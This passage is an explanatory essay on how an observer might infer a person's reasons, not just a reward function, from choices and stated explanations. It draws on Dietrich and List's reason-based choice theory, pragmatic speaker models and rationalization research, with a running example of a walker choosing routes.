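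Partial knowledge of the planner may also be enough. If the observer assumes that β is positive, so that the walker chooses the better route more often than the worse one, the observer can rule out the negated reward. This assumption doesn't rule out a walker who acts purely from habit, so the observer needs further assumptions, but perhaps not a complete theory of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann point to work that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. An observer could also learn a person's characteristic errors from tasks where the goal is already known, and then allow for them elsewhere. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps.

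Some errors also do little harm. An app that plans the walker's usual trip can get the scale of the rewards or the value of β wrong without recommending a worse route. An observer who wants to know the walker's reasons can't tolerate such errors. Asking the walker might supply the missing assumption, but an answer is also behaviour, and the observer can't treat it as evidence without some view of how people's words relate to their wants.

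## What a reason is and how it differs from a reward

Asked why they take the park path, the walker might answer "because it's quiet", which is a reason. A reward function that scores the park path at −3 and the street at −5 records only that the walker prefers the park path. If the function has a separate weight for quiet, it also suggests what the walker prefers about that path. Whether that weight counts as a reason depends on which meaning of "reason" we use.

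### Reasons and mere causes

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivates anyone. If traffic fumes on the street harm a walker's lungs, that is a normative reason to take the park path, even if the walker has never thought about fumes. A motivating reason is a consideration the person acted on, which for this walker may be that the park is quiet. Other things influence a choice without being reasons. Suppose the walker is slightly more likely to turn towards the park because their front gate opens that way. The gate's direction helps cause the choice, but it doesn't count in favour of the park path, and the walker doesn't think it does.

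An observer who wants to know why someone acted is looking for motivating reasons. These can be hard to identify because, as the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), a person can have a reason for an act and do the act, yet not do it for that reason. The walker likes quiet, knows that the park is quiet, and takes the park path, but may have taken it today only because they hoped to meet a friend. In that case, their liking for quiet would justify the choice and would have predicted it, but did not cause it.

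Davidson's solution was to treat the "because" as causal, so that people act for a reason when the relevant desire and belief cause the action. He later described a case in which this is not enough. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and this wish unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His wish caused him to let go, but it was not his reason for letting go. The desire must cause the action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what the right way is.

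### Properties, salience and weighing

Standard choice theory does not make this distinction because it takes a person's preferences as given, without explaining where they come from. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) proposes that preferences result from a person's motivating reasons together with a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of those reasons. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives the fullest version of the theory as an account of choice.

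The theory begins with a set of options and a set of contexts. Each context makes some of the options available and may have other features, such as background music. A property is anything that an option in a context either has or lacks. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as a yoghurt being low in fat. Others depend on what else is available, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on the shelf. Others describe only the context, such as music playing. Dietrich and List write $P(x,K)$ for all the properties that option $x$ has in context $K$.

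Nobody considers all of these. Few shoppers care whether the label has an even number of letters. The properties that a person does care about in context $K$ are the motivationally salient ones, $M(K)$. The person therefore sees each option as a bundle containing only its salient properties:

$$x_K = P(x,K) \cap M(K)$$

The weighing relation, written ≥, ranks these bundles. The person chooses an option $x$ if $x_K \geq y_K$ for every available option $y$. Salience can change between contexts, but the weighing relation stays fixed. The theory also requires that the same things be salient in any two contexts with the same context properties, so a modeller who thinks that someone cared about different things on two occasions must point to some difference between the occasions.

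Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give an example with cakes that are sweet or not and healthy or not. The person's weighing relation is

$$\{\text{sweet, healthy}\} > \{\text{healthy}\} > \{\text{sweet}\} > \{\ \}$$

A person might prefer a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet cake that isn't healthy when both properties are salient. When only sweetness is salient, the healthy cake has no salient properties, so the preference reverses, even though the person's ranking of bundles of properties (the weighing relation) stays the same.

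In the 2016 paper, four dinner guests choose from a fruit basket. Bonnie always wants the largest fruit. Pauline thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind, and considers size only after that. Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets unless there is chocolate in the basket. The smell makes him hungry, and then he wants the largest. William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then he chooses like Bonnie. The table applies these rules to a basket with two small apples and one big banana, then to the same basket with a small chocolate-covered pear added.

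| Guest | Without the pear | With the pear |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Either apple | Either apple |
| Coco | Any fruit | Banana |
| William | Either apple | Banana |

William chooses an apple over a banana, but switches to the banana when someone adds a pear that he doesn't take. No fixed ranking of the fruits could produce this, but a change in which properties are salient to him explains it. The smell of chocolate can cause him to choose the banana by changing which properties are salient, but it isn't one of his reasons, because he doesn't choose the banana for its connection with chocolate. The theory also covers normative reasons. The 2012 paper compares the properties that are salient to a person with those that ought to be, according to some standard, so that a modeller can describe someone as having the right preference for the wrong reason.

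### What it takes to recover a reason

In these terms, recovering a person's reason for choosing one option over another means finding which properties were salient to them in that context, which of those each option had, and how the person ranks the two resulting sets of properties. Predicting the choice is not enough, because a taste for shade can predict the walker's choices even when only quiet was salient to them. Davidson's problem adds the condition that the salient properties must be the ones that moved the person on that occasion, not just ones they would be glad to find.

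One way to test whether a property is a person's reason is to change it and keep everything else the same. If the walker goes through the park for the quiet, a week of drilling there should send them back to the street. But they may keep going through the park if they also value the shade enough to go for that alone, so staying with the park doesn't prove that quiet played no part. Dietrich and List similarly suggest that a modeller should, as far as possible, treat a property as salient only if it makes an observable difference to what the person chooses.

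They also see no strong scientific reason to limit the evidence to choices, and mention verbal reports and brain measurements. They suggest that people may know how they see their options better than they know what caused that view. For example, William might correctly report that he wanted the biggest fruit without knowing that chocolate influenced him. This is a hypothesis, and experiments in which people misreport their reasons count against relying on it too heavily.

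### When a weighted reward is enough

Each part of Dietrich and List's account has a counterpart in the weighted-feature reward that IRL usually infers.

| Dietrich and List's account | Weighted-feature reward |
|---|---|
| Properties, which an option has or lacks | Features, which can also be numbers, such as minutes |
| Salient properties, which can vary with the context | Features with weights other than zero, fixed across contexts |
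| A weighing relation over whole combinations | A sum with one weight for each feature |
| A ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked | A number for every option, so every pair has a ranking |
| The person takes a top-ranked option | The person usually takes a better option |

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) describes a special case in which reasons and rewards coincide. Suppose each property has a numerical weight, and one combination of properties ranks above another exactly when its weights add up to more. If the same properties are also salient in every context, the person's reasons amount to a weighted-feature reward in which each feature is 1 or 0. An IRL algorithm that found the right features and weights for such a person would have recovered their reasons, apart from the noise in their choices.

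A weighted sum of properties fails when the value of one property depends on another. A walker may like a quiet path in daylight but find it frightening after dark. Quiet then needs a positive weight by day and a negative one by night, so no single weight fits both. Dietrich and List cite the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who argues that moral reasons often behave like this. Illegality usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour if the point is to protest against an unjust law. An engineer can handle the walker's case by adding a feature for "quiet and dark". A reward function that can assign any number to any situation can represent all such cases, so this is a limitation of simple sums and not of rewards in general.

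### What a reward leaves out

A reward function also does not separately represent changes in salience. Suppose a church bell rang on exactly the three mornings when the walker took the street, and that the bell makes the walker think about the time and forget about the noise. Speed was then salient on those three mornings and quiet was salient on the others, and the walker always chose the better route by whichever was salient. The noisily rational model treats the three mornings as mistakes. If the bell starts ringing every morning, the model will still predict the park 88% of the time, while the walker will take the street every day.

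Adding the bell as a feature doesn't help, because it rings whichever route the walker takes and so adds the same amount to both routes' rewards. The engineer would need a feature such as "quick while the bell is ringing". The predictions would then be right, but the reward function would represent the walker as having a special preference for speed while the bell rings, when in fact the bell changes what the walker notices.

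Some considerations, which the philosopher Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons, exclude others without outweighing them. Suppose the walker has promised their daughter that on Fridays they will choose the route only by what she would like. On Fridays, quiet does not count, however quiet the path is. A reward function could imitate this with a penalty of 5 on the park path, which would outweigh a weight of 4 for quiet. But if the council closed the road beside the park and the quiet became worth 6, the penalty would be too small, although the promise would still apply. Exclusion also differs from putting one consideration first. Pauline puts politeness before size, but she still uses size to choose between two polite options.

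In Dietrich and List's model, quiet would stop being salient on Fridays. They allow one property to crowd out another, and cite Richard Titmuss's 1970 comparison of unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States. Titmuss suggested that people who concentrate on the payment can lose sight of the good they are doing. But the model treats two different cases alike. A paid donor may simply forget about the patients, while the walker remembers the quiet and thinks it would be wrong to act on it.

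Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, come closer to representing the walker's view. They say that one argument "trumps" another if the person thinks it makes the other ineffective. Suppose someone argues that option A should rank above option B because it is better on three criteria and worse on only one. Another person replies that it makes no sense to treat the criteria equally. This reply stops the first argument from supporting A, without itself supporting B. If a further argument shows that the criteria do matter equally, the first argument may recover its force. A sum of weights has no equivalent, because the only way to counter a positive term is to add a negative one.

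### Different reasons, the same verdicts

Even long observation of a person's choices can fail to reveal which properties were salient to them, and therefore their reasons. Dietrich and List's 2017 paper shows why by applying the same mathematics to moral theories. It replaces the properties that motivate a person with those that a theory treats as morally relevant, and the person's choices with the theory's verdicts about which acts are permissible. Different sets of relevant properties and weighing relations can produce exactly the same verdicts. Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content (the verdicts).

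Ethical egoism, the view that everyone should pursue their own interests, can be stated in two ways. In one version, Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Bob's welfare matters when Bob is choosing, so the relevant property changes with the person. In the other, the same property, "the welfare of whoever is choosing", matters for everyone. Ann should make the same choices under both versions, and so should Bob, but the versions differ on whether what matters is the same for everyone.

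The church bell is another such case. The bell may change what is salient to the walker, or the walker may always care about speed, quiet and whether the bell is ringing, and rank combinations of all three.

| Morning | Salience changes with the bell | Everything is always salient |
|---|---|---|
| No bell | Park {quiet} beats street { } | Park {quiet} beats street {quick} |
| Bell | Street {quick} beats park { } | Street {quick, bell} beats park {quiet, bell} |

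Both explanations fit all 25 mornings and predict the same choices if the bell rings every day. The explanation in the left-hand column is compatible with a simple sum of weights but requires salience to change. The one in the right-hand column keeps salience fixed, but no simple sum can represent it, because adding "bell" to both bundles reverses their ranking.

A quiet path without trees could resolve the ambiguity between quiet and shade, but watching more choices in more places can't show that salience changed. Dietrich and List proved that whenever a reason-based account with changing salience fits a set of verdicts, an account with fixed salience fits them too, using properties from the same list. Watching choices can still rule out other accounts, such as one that explains Pauline's choices by the size and kind of each fruit alone, since what she takes depends on what else is in the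 basket.

The result also depends on which properties the modeller allows. If "being this option in this context" counts as a property, the modeller can find reasons to fit any choices, and the explanation is only that the person preferred what they chose. Dietrich and List therefore require the modeller to start with a list of psychologically plausible properties. This is an assumption about people that comes from outside the data, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Dietrich and List reply that ordinary choice theory needs such an assumption too, because a theorist who describes options so finely that none occurs twice can find a preference ordering to fit any behaviour.

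### Is salience enough to make something a reason?

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes their theory as "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory" with some added flexibility. Multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool in applied decision analysis, represents each option as a list of attributes and evaluates the whole list, so a weighted-feature reward is a simple case of it. The added flexibility is that the relevant attributes can change with the context. Schwarz likes the older theory and finds the addition interesting, but he isn't entirely convinced that it is needed. Menu-dependent choices, such as Pauline's, don't require it.

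His more serious objection concerns what makes a property salient. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup is salient predicts your choice correctly, although the colour isn't your reason for it. Dietrich and List could answer that a property is salient only if it is one of the person's reasons, but then salience can't explain what a reason is without circularity. The objection seems right, so their theory describes the structure of a person's reasons without solving Davidson's problem. An observer still needs some other way to find out whether you chose for the taste or the colour, and could start by serving the coffee in a blue cup.

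Schwarz also points out that many ordinary reasons are not properties that anyone values. For example, you carry an umbrella because it is raining. You don't care about the rain for its own sake, and it will rain whether or not you take the umbrella. You care about staying dry, and the rain is a reason because it makes staying dry depend on the umbrella. Schwarz therefore distinguishes what ultimately matters to a person from facts that show which option will promote it, and argues that Dietrich and List model only what ultimately matters.

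This distinction affects how a learning system should interpret explanations. If the walker says "I took the park because they're digging up the street", they may dislike only noise and be reporting where it is today. In IRL terms, part of the remark would then belong in the model of the environment, not in the reward function. A naive system might instead give roadworks a negative weight and later steer the walker away from silent ones.

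Others doubt that there is anything to recover. Dietrich and List note that many economists treat a preference as only a convenient summary of what someone chooses. On this view a reason would be a more elaborate summary, and if the two explanations of the bell mornings predict the same choices, it makes no sense to ask which is true. Dietrich and List compare this with instrumentalism in the philosophy of science, which holds that theories are tools for organising observations and that the choice between two equally successful tools matters little. They reject this view of preferences, and in the 2017 paper they argue that anyone who thinks moral reasons are important should reject its moral counterpart.

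The sceptic has a point, since the 2012 paper allows a reading in which the weighing relation describes only how a person is disposed to choose. But the sceptic's argument works only if choices are the only evidence. A walker whose attention shifts when the bell rings and one who has the bell in mind every morning may look at different things on the way out, and may give different answers when asked what they were thinking about. If so, the two explanations make different predictions, though not about which route the walker takes.

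### Whether preferences are basic

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as the basic facts about what people want. A preference only ranks one option above another, while the person's reasons and values explain the ranking. People construct their preferences from those values, often at the moment of choosing, so a system that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways the person would endorse.

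One proposed model of decisions has three steps. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs the results against each other as far as possible, and finally decides. The weighing step can fail. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom might find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it represents this case as a preference or a tie. The case differs from a tie because someone who was indifferent would let a small sum of money settle the choice.

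Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that features can capture the standards people use. A system can measure whether a path has trees, but to judge whether an action is helpful, it has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. They think a system could in principle infer such standards by working backwards from decisions, as IRL does, but that decisions alone may contain too little information. They suggest drawing on language models, which learn a good deal about how people use words like "helpful".

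Supporters of the preference-based view have a good defence. They can accept that people have reasons and say that a reward function summarises the outcome of those reasons in a compact form that a machine can use. An assistant choosing between two routes, they can add, needs only the outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They regard a single reward as reasonable in narrow settings where people readily trade their values against one another, and they give planning a trip as an example. The walker's navigation app is used in such a setting.

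A defender can also cite Dietrich and List's 2012 paper, which offers a second reading of the theory. On this reading, the weighing relation is a stable preference over options as the person sees them. The walker's preferences would then never change, and the bell would only alter how the routes appear. Preferences remain basic, but an observer who wants to learn them must first know how the person sees the options. Listing the routes and recording which one the walker takes doesn't supply that information.

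Reasons and rewards differ most over unfamiliar options. Someone's preference for teaching over banking is little help in predicting whether they would like nursing. It helps much more to know that they chose teaching in order to contribute to society, because nursing also contributes to society. A weighted-feature reward can make the same prediction if "contributes to society" is among its features and has the right weight, but past choices may not be enough to determine that weight.

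## How a stated reason can enter the inference

Suppose someone asks the walker why they take the park path, and the walker answers "because it's quiet". An observer could believe the answer outright or ignore it. Bayes' rule offers a middle course, which is to treat the answer as evidence and ask how much likelier the walker was to give it if quiet is what they care about. For a choice $c$ and an utterance $u$,

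$$P(R \mid c, u) \propto P(R) \times P(c \mid R) \times P(u \mid R, c)$$

The first two factors are the prior and the choice model of Bayesian IRL. The third is a model of the speaker, which gives the probability that someone with reward $R$ who made choice $c$ would say those words. It depends on the choice as well as the reward because people explain what they did. If the walker took the street, they would be unlikely to say "because it's quiet", even if they love quiet.

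### What the walker's answer is worth

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the walker cares only about quiet or only about shade. Either kind of walker would choose the park path with probability 0.88, so the choice doesn't favour either hypothesis. Suppose also that a walker who cares about quiet says "because it's quiet" with probability 0.8, and one who cares about shade says it with probability 0.2. If the observer hears this reason, the probability that the walker cares about quiet becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80.

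When the quiet, unshaded path opens beside the street, the quiet-lover would take it with probability 0.88 and the shade-lover with probability 0.12. The observer should therefore expect the walker to take it with probability 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.73, up from 0.50 before the walker spoke.

But people may say "because it's quiet" just because it sounds good. If everyone says it with probability 0.8, whatever their real reason, the observer learns nothing from it. If half of all walkers answer this way and the rest speak as before, a shade-lover says it with probability 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2.

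| Who says "because it's quiet" | Probability if quiet matters | Probability if shade matters | Belief in quiet afterwards | Quiet, unshaded path chosen over street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people who care about quiet | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Half of speakers say it because it sounds good | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Everyone says it because it sounds good | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

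Asking again has limited value. In the middle row, a shade-lover who habitually gives the good-sounding answer will keep giving it, so belief in quiet can't rise above 0.67 however often the walker repeats it. An observer who counted each repetition as independent evidence would reach 0.99 after ten. Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the signals are independent of each other once the reward is known. A habit of speech breaks that condition, and so does an explanation that depends on the choice it explains.

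They also suggest that a robot should ask for the kind of feedback it expects to be most informative. Fully resolving a question with two equally likely answers gives one bit of information. If the walker can answer only "quiet" or "shade", with the probabilities in the top row, asking once gives 0.28 bits on average. Watching one choice between the street and the new path gives 0.47 bits, and watching another morning on the old routes gives none. So asking is a good option mainly when no such new path exists.

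### How speakers choose their words

The 0.8 and 0.2 were made up for the example. To derive such numbers, researchers need a theory of why people say what they say. The simplest is that speakers say something true, and a literal listener rules out only what the words contradict. Suppose the walker might care about quiet, shade or both, with equal probability, and might answer "quiet", "shade" or "quiet and shade". A literal listener who hears "quiet" rules out the possibility that the walker cares only about shade, and gives the other two possibilities a probability of 0.50 each.

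Most listeners would conclude more than that. If shade mattered too, why didn't the walker mention it? The Rational Speech Acts framework, a model from cognitive science, describes this reasoning in three steps. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, give a formula for each step. In simplified notation, the formulas are

$$P_{\text{literal}}(R \mid u) \propto \text{True}(u, R), \qquad P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid R) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(u, R)), \qquad P_{\text{pragmatic}}(R \mid u) \propto P(R) \times P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid R)$$

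Here $\text{True}(u, R)$ is 1 if the utterance $u$ is true of someone with reward $R$ and 0 if it is false. The literal listener uses only this value. The speaker prefers utterances with a high utility $U$, which is usually the logarithm of $P_{\text{literal}}$, a measure of how strongly the utterance would lead a literal listener to the truth. The pragmatic listener assumes that such a speaker chose the utterance and infers the reward from it, as IRL infers a reward from a choice.

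With β = 1, a walker who cares about both would say "quiet and shade" half the time and "quiet" a quarter of the time, because the longer answer is more informative. A walker who cares only about quiet always says "quiet". On hearing "quiet", the pragmatic listener therefore assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80 to quiet alone and 0.20 to both. The increase from the literal listener's 0.50 is large, and it rests only on the walker not mentioning shade. If the walker was merely being brief, the increase is unwarranted and 0.50 was the right estimate.

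Sumers and colleagues changed the speaker's aim. Their speaker wants the listener to collect as much reward as possible. The speaker thinks about the choice in front of the listener and about later choices that the speaker will not be there to guide:

$$U = \frac{1}{H} U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the utterance. At $H = 1$ the best thing to say is usually an instruction, such as "take the park path". At longer horizons a description of the reward, such as "quiet is good", works better because it also applies to paths the speaker has never seen. A stated reason is more like a description than an instruction, so under this model people should give reasons when they expect the listener to act alone later.

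Under this model, a listener can also read too much into a remark. If the walker only meant to settle today's route, "the quiet one" may not be a guide to choosing other routes. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) simulated a listener who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had in mind. This listener overgeneralised and did worse than one who took the words literally. To avoid this, Sumers and colleagues propose inferring the horizon and the reward together, since an instruction suggests a short horizon and a description suggests a long one.

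But a speaker who cares only about helping the listener has reason to exaggerate, and may say that quiet is worth 4 when it is worth 2 if this gets the app to choose better. Participants in Sumers and colleagues' experiment regularly chose the true description instead, which suggests that people put some value on accuracy itself. That is reassuring for anyone trying to recover reasons from what people say.

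### Pointing at an option or explaining it

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied a related ambiguity. A customer who says "the JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue, or may be using the airline's name to pick out a flight they want for its price. Their model mixes the two possibilities:

$$P(u \mid R, c) = \alpha\, P(u \mid c) + (1 - \alpha)\, P(u \mid R)$$

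The first term covers words that identify the choice, and the second covers words that describe the reward. If α is 0.5 and both kinds of walker are equally likely to identify the park path as "the quiet one", the top row's 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.65 and 0.35, and the belief that the walker values quiet reaches only 0.65. These two uses are less likely to be confused in an answer to "why?" than in a request, since the walker doesn't need to identify the route.

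To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers in a flight-booking game. One player received preferences, given as weights on eight features of a flight, and described the flight they wanted from each set of three. The other player, or later the model, tried to work out the preferences. The researchers then measured how often the inferred weights led to the best flight in 1,000 new sets of three.

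| Evidence the model used | Best flight picked in new sets |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words referred to | 52.8% |
| Only what the words suggested about preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would score 33%, and knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would score about 60%. The words helped most in the early rounds, because speakers tended to mention the features that mattered most to them. In later rounds they kept mentioning the same features, while each new flight gave some information about all eight weights. Lin and colleagues calculated that a system that always relied on the right kind of evidence would reach 62.9%, so the fixed mixture was far from perfect.

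These figures show that ordinary language carries information about a reward that the choice alone does not. The study could not test whether people know their own reasons, because the researchers supplied the preferences and the players only had to read them off the screen.

### Speech as one more noisily rational choice

Jeon and colleagues fit language into the same formula as every other kind of feedback. The speaker chooses from a set of possible utterances, each of which stands for the behaviours consistent with it, and is more likely to choose an utterance whose behaviours are better on average. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot standing still, but someone who wanted that would have said so. The formula accounts for this by comparing the instruction with the alternatives.

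The scheme suits instructions better than reasons. When only the street and the park are available, "take a quiet route" and "take a shaded route" both send the listener through the park. The two requests earn the same reward under either hypothesis, so the speaker's choice between them gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true. The choice becomes informative when the listener also considers the quiet, unshaded path, which is worth −3 to a quiet-lover and −7 to a shade-lover. "A quiet route" now covers two paths and is worth −3 on average to the quiet-lover and −5 to the shade-lover. "A shaded route" still means the park and is worth −3 to both. With β = 1, the quiet-lover asks for a quiet route half the time and the shade-lover does so 12% of the time, so after that request the listener's belief that the speaker is a quiet-lover rises to 0.81.

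In this model, a reason is informative only insofar as it would call for different behaviour in another situation. This is a fair account of why reasons are useful to an assistant, but it leaves out the direct link in Lin and colleagues' model, which lets a person report a preference whether or not it would change what the listener does.

### Reasons that point to other wants

The walker may also value quiet as a means to something else. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx proposes writing the value of an outcome as

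$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth in itself and each impact is the difference it is expected to make to another outcome $x_i$ that the person cares about. If flu would cost Miriam 100, and the vaccine cuts her chance of catching it from 10% to 4%, the vaccination is worth 6 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing.

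De Font-Reaulx warns that IRL may conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself. A decision process that contains both the vaccination and the flu can avoid this by putting the reward on the flu alone. But potential shaping, which redistributes reward without changing behaviour, means that her choices may not show which version is right, however many are observed. Her remark "I don't want to catch flu" can distinguish the two versions if the observer has a sound model of her as a speaker.

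It also means the observer needs hypotheses about beliefs as well as wants. If the walker likes quiet because they phone their mother on the way to work, "because it's quiet" is true but doesn't reliably predict their route on days when she is away.

### Speech is also behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function still applies when explanations are included, because speaking is also behaviour. If sentences count as actions, the walker's policy covers both the route they take and what they say about it. For any reward function, some planner then produces exactly those routes and sentences. For example, a walker who hates quiet, reliably picks the worse route and reliably says the opposite of what they want behaves just like one who loves quiet, chooses well and tells the truth.

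If we swap the speaker probabilities in the top row of the table, to 0.2 for the quiet-lover and 0.8 for the shade-lover, the observer's belief that the walker wants quiet after saying "because it's quiet" falls to 0.20. The walker's words are the same under both sets of probabilities. Recording more of them would not tell the observer which set is right, because the observer never sees the motive to compare them with.

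So speech helps only if the observer assumes a link between words and motives. Speech is still useful because that assumption can be modest. "People who say they like something usually do" is easier to accept than a complete theory of human error, and an observer who accepts it can reject the hypothesis that the walker hates quiet.

Choices in new surroundings can then test that assumption, if the observer trusts the model of choice. Suppose half of all walkers care only about quiet and half only about shade, and an observer watches those who said "because it's quiet" choose between the new path and the street. If the top row of the table is right, 73% of them will take the path. If half of speakers say whatever sounds good, 59% will. About a hundred walkers would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases. The observer still assumes that people mostly choose what they want, but no longer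 has to guess how honest they are.

### Can language models supply the assumption?

People routinely make judgements that, according to the theorem, cannot be derived from observation alone. They assume a chess champion's weak move is a mistake in a match for a large prize, but suspect kindness when the opponent is the champion's small daughter. Much of what people write contains judgements like these, so a language model trained on that writing may have learned the assumptions behind them. One proposal is to have a language model supply the assumptions needed to infer motive from behaviour, including speech.

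Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, built a system along these lines. A language model reads a description of a scene and writes a small formal model of what the agent might want, what it can see and what each action does. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule to the agent's movements. In one set of tests, a player crosses a maze of locked doors to reach one of several gems. The pictures stay the same, but the written rules vary, so a key might open one door, every door of its colour, or only doors of another colour. The system's estimates of which gem the player wanted were closer to people's estimates than were direct answers from several language models, or answers from a version in which the language model wrote the formal model and then guessed the answer itself.

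These results support a limited version of the proposal. The language model filled in the possible goals and the rules of the scene, but the researchers specified that the agent is noisily rational. The theorem requires that kind of assumption, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model can supply what the theorem needs. Ying and colleagues also scored the system by its agreement with human judges, because they think such judgements have no ground truth. Agreement with onlookers is good evidence of shared common sense but weaker evidence of what moved a particular person. The direct answers came from models released by early 2025, and today's much stronger models might narrow the gap.

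Common sense should be enough to reject the explanation that the walker hates quiet and always chooses badly, but it may not be enough to choose between quiet and shade as the reason. A language model learns about motives largely from what people write about them, so if people tend to write "quiet" because it sounds good, the model will learn that walkers like quiet. Its training text shows how often people give a reason, but seldom how often they give it when it is false. The observer still needs a check from outside the text, such as the new path.

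### When people need to justify themselves

A speaker may also have a motive to be wrong. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, model someone who makes a choice, learns how things turned out, and then chooses again while trying to make sense of the first choice. At that point the person picks both an action and a "rationale", a set of preferences that they could plausibly hold. They maximise

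$$(1-\gamma)\, u(a_1, a_2, s) + \gamma \left[ v(a_1, a_2, s) - \max_{\hat a_1, \hat a_2} v(\hat a_1, \hat a_2, s) \right]$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two actions, $s$ is what the person learned in between, $u$ is their real utility and $v$ is the rationale. The bracket compares what they did with the best they could have done if $v$ were their real preferences. It is zero if they have nothing to regret and negative otherwise. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about being able to justify themselves.

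In their example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. The game is really worth $180 to him, and driving through the storm is as bad for him as losing $200. If he stays home, he loses $100, and no rationale can make the purchase look good. If he goes, he loses $120, but he can tell himself that the game is worth $300 or more, which would make both buying the ticket and driving through the snow the right choices. His total is then (1 − γ) × −120, which is better than −100 whenever γ is above 1/6. If the ticket had been free, he would have stayed home and had nothing to explain.

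An observer trying to learn how much Bob likes basketball is likely to overestimate it. The $100 is gone either way, so under a standard model of choice, the drive implies that the game is worth more than 200 to him. If asked, Bob will, on this theory, sincerely put it at 300 or more. The drive and the answer seem to confirm each other, but both are misleading because the same need for justification produced them. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make the observer more confident in the error.

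The theory does limit the distortion, because Bob can adopt only psychologically plausible rationales. He can persuade himself that he loves basketball, but not that he would enjoy eating the ticket. If the ticket were a financial option that lost another $20 when used in a snowstorm, he would let it expire, because every plausible rationale prefers more money to less. Quiet and shade are both plausible reasons to like a park, so a walker could still adopt either one as a rationale.

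The direction of the error is predictable too. Eyster and colleagues analyze cases in which the two actions and the strength of the rationale each make more of the others worthwhile. They prove that if the first action turns out to have been too high or too low, the second action and the rationale will, if anything, err in the same direction. For example, a walker who paid extra for a house by the park and then found it noisier than expected is predicted to use the path more than is worthwhile and praise it more than they otherwise would. If the first choice had turned out well, the walker would have no such reason to distort anything. An observer could therefore ask for explanations before the outcome is known, or give more weight to explanations of choices that nobody regrets.

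Evidence on the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist because of money already spent, gives the theory some support. Eyster and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which the effect was much larger when people were responsible for the original investment. Another study they cite found that companies held on to acquisitions whose cost had risen by chance after the deal, but much less so once the chief executive who made the deal had left. Other studies have found no sunk-cost effect, so γ presumably varies a good deal between people and settings.

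The same mathematics describes an employee who has to defend past decisions to a manager and can influence the standard the manager uses to judge them. In that case γ is the employee's influence over the standard, and no self-deception is involved. People who are asked to explain their choices to a learning system could be in a similar position.

Eyster and colleagues also prove that choices alone can reveal both the real utility and the available rationales, up to a change of units. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the proof assumes that the person maximises the formula above, which fixes the planner in advance. The proof also assumes that the observer can see choices from a rich collection of menus of lotteries.

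### Learning reasons as rules

The methods so far turn a reason into evidence about a number. An alternative is to store it as a rule. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) builds on work by the philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty on acquiring such rules one case at a time. In Horty's logic, a reason is a default rule, $X \to Y$: if $X$ is true, do $Y$, unless a stronger rule conflicts with it. A priority ordering determines which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

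In their example, a robot is delivering a package across a narrow bridge. If someone is on the bridge, the robot should wait, since it would otherwise push them into the water. If someone is drowning, it should go to the rescue. The two rules conflict when the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person drowning. The program finds the rules that apply, discards any that a higher-ranked rule defeats, and keeps a set that the robot can obey all at once. If the priorities leave several such sets, it picks one at random. The robot then chooses the remaining action that best serves its delivery.

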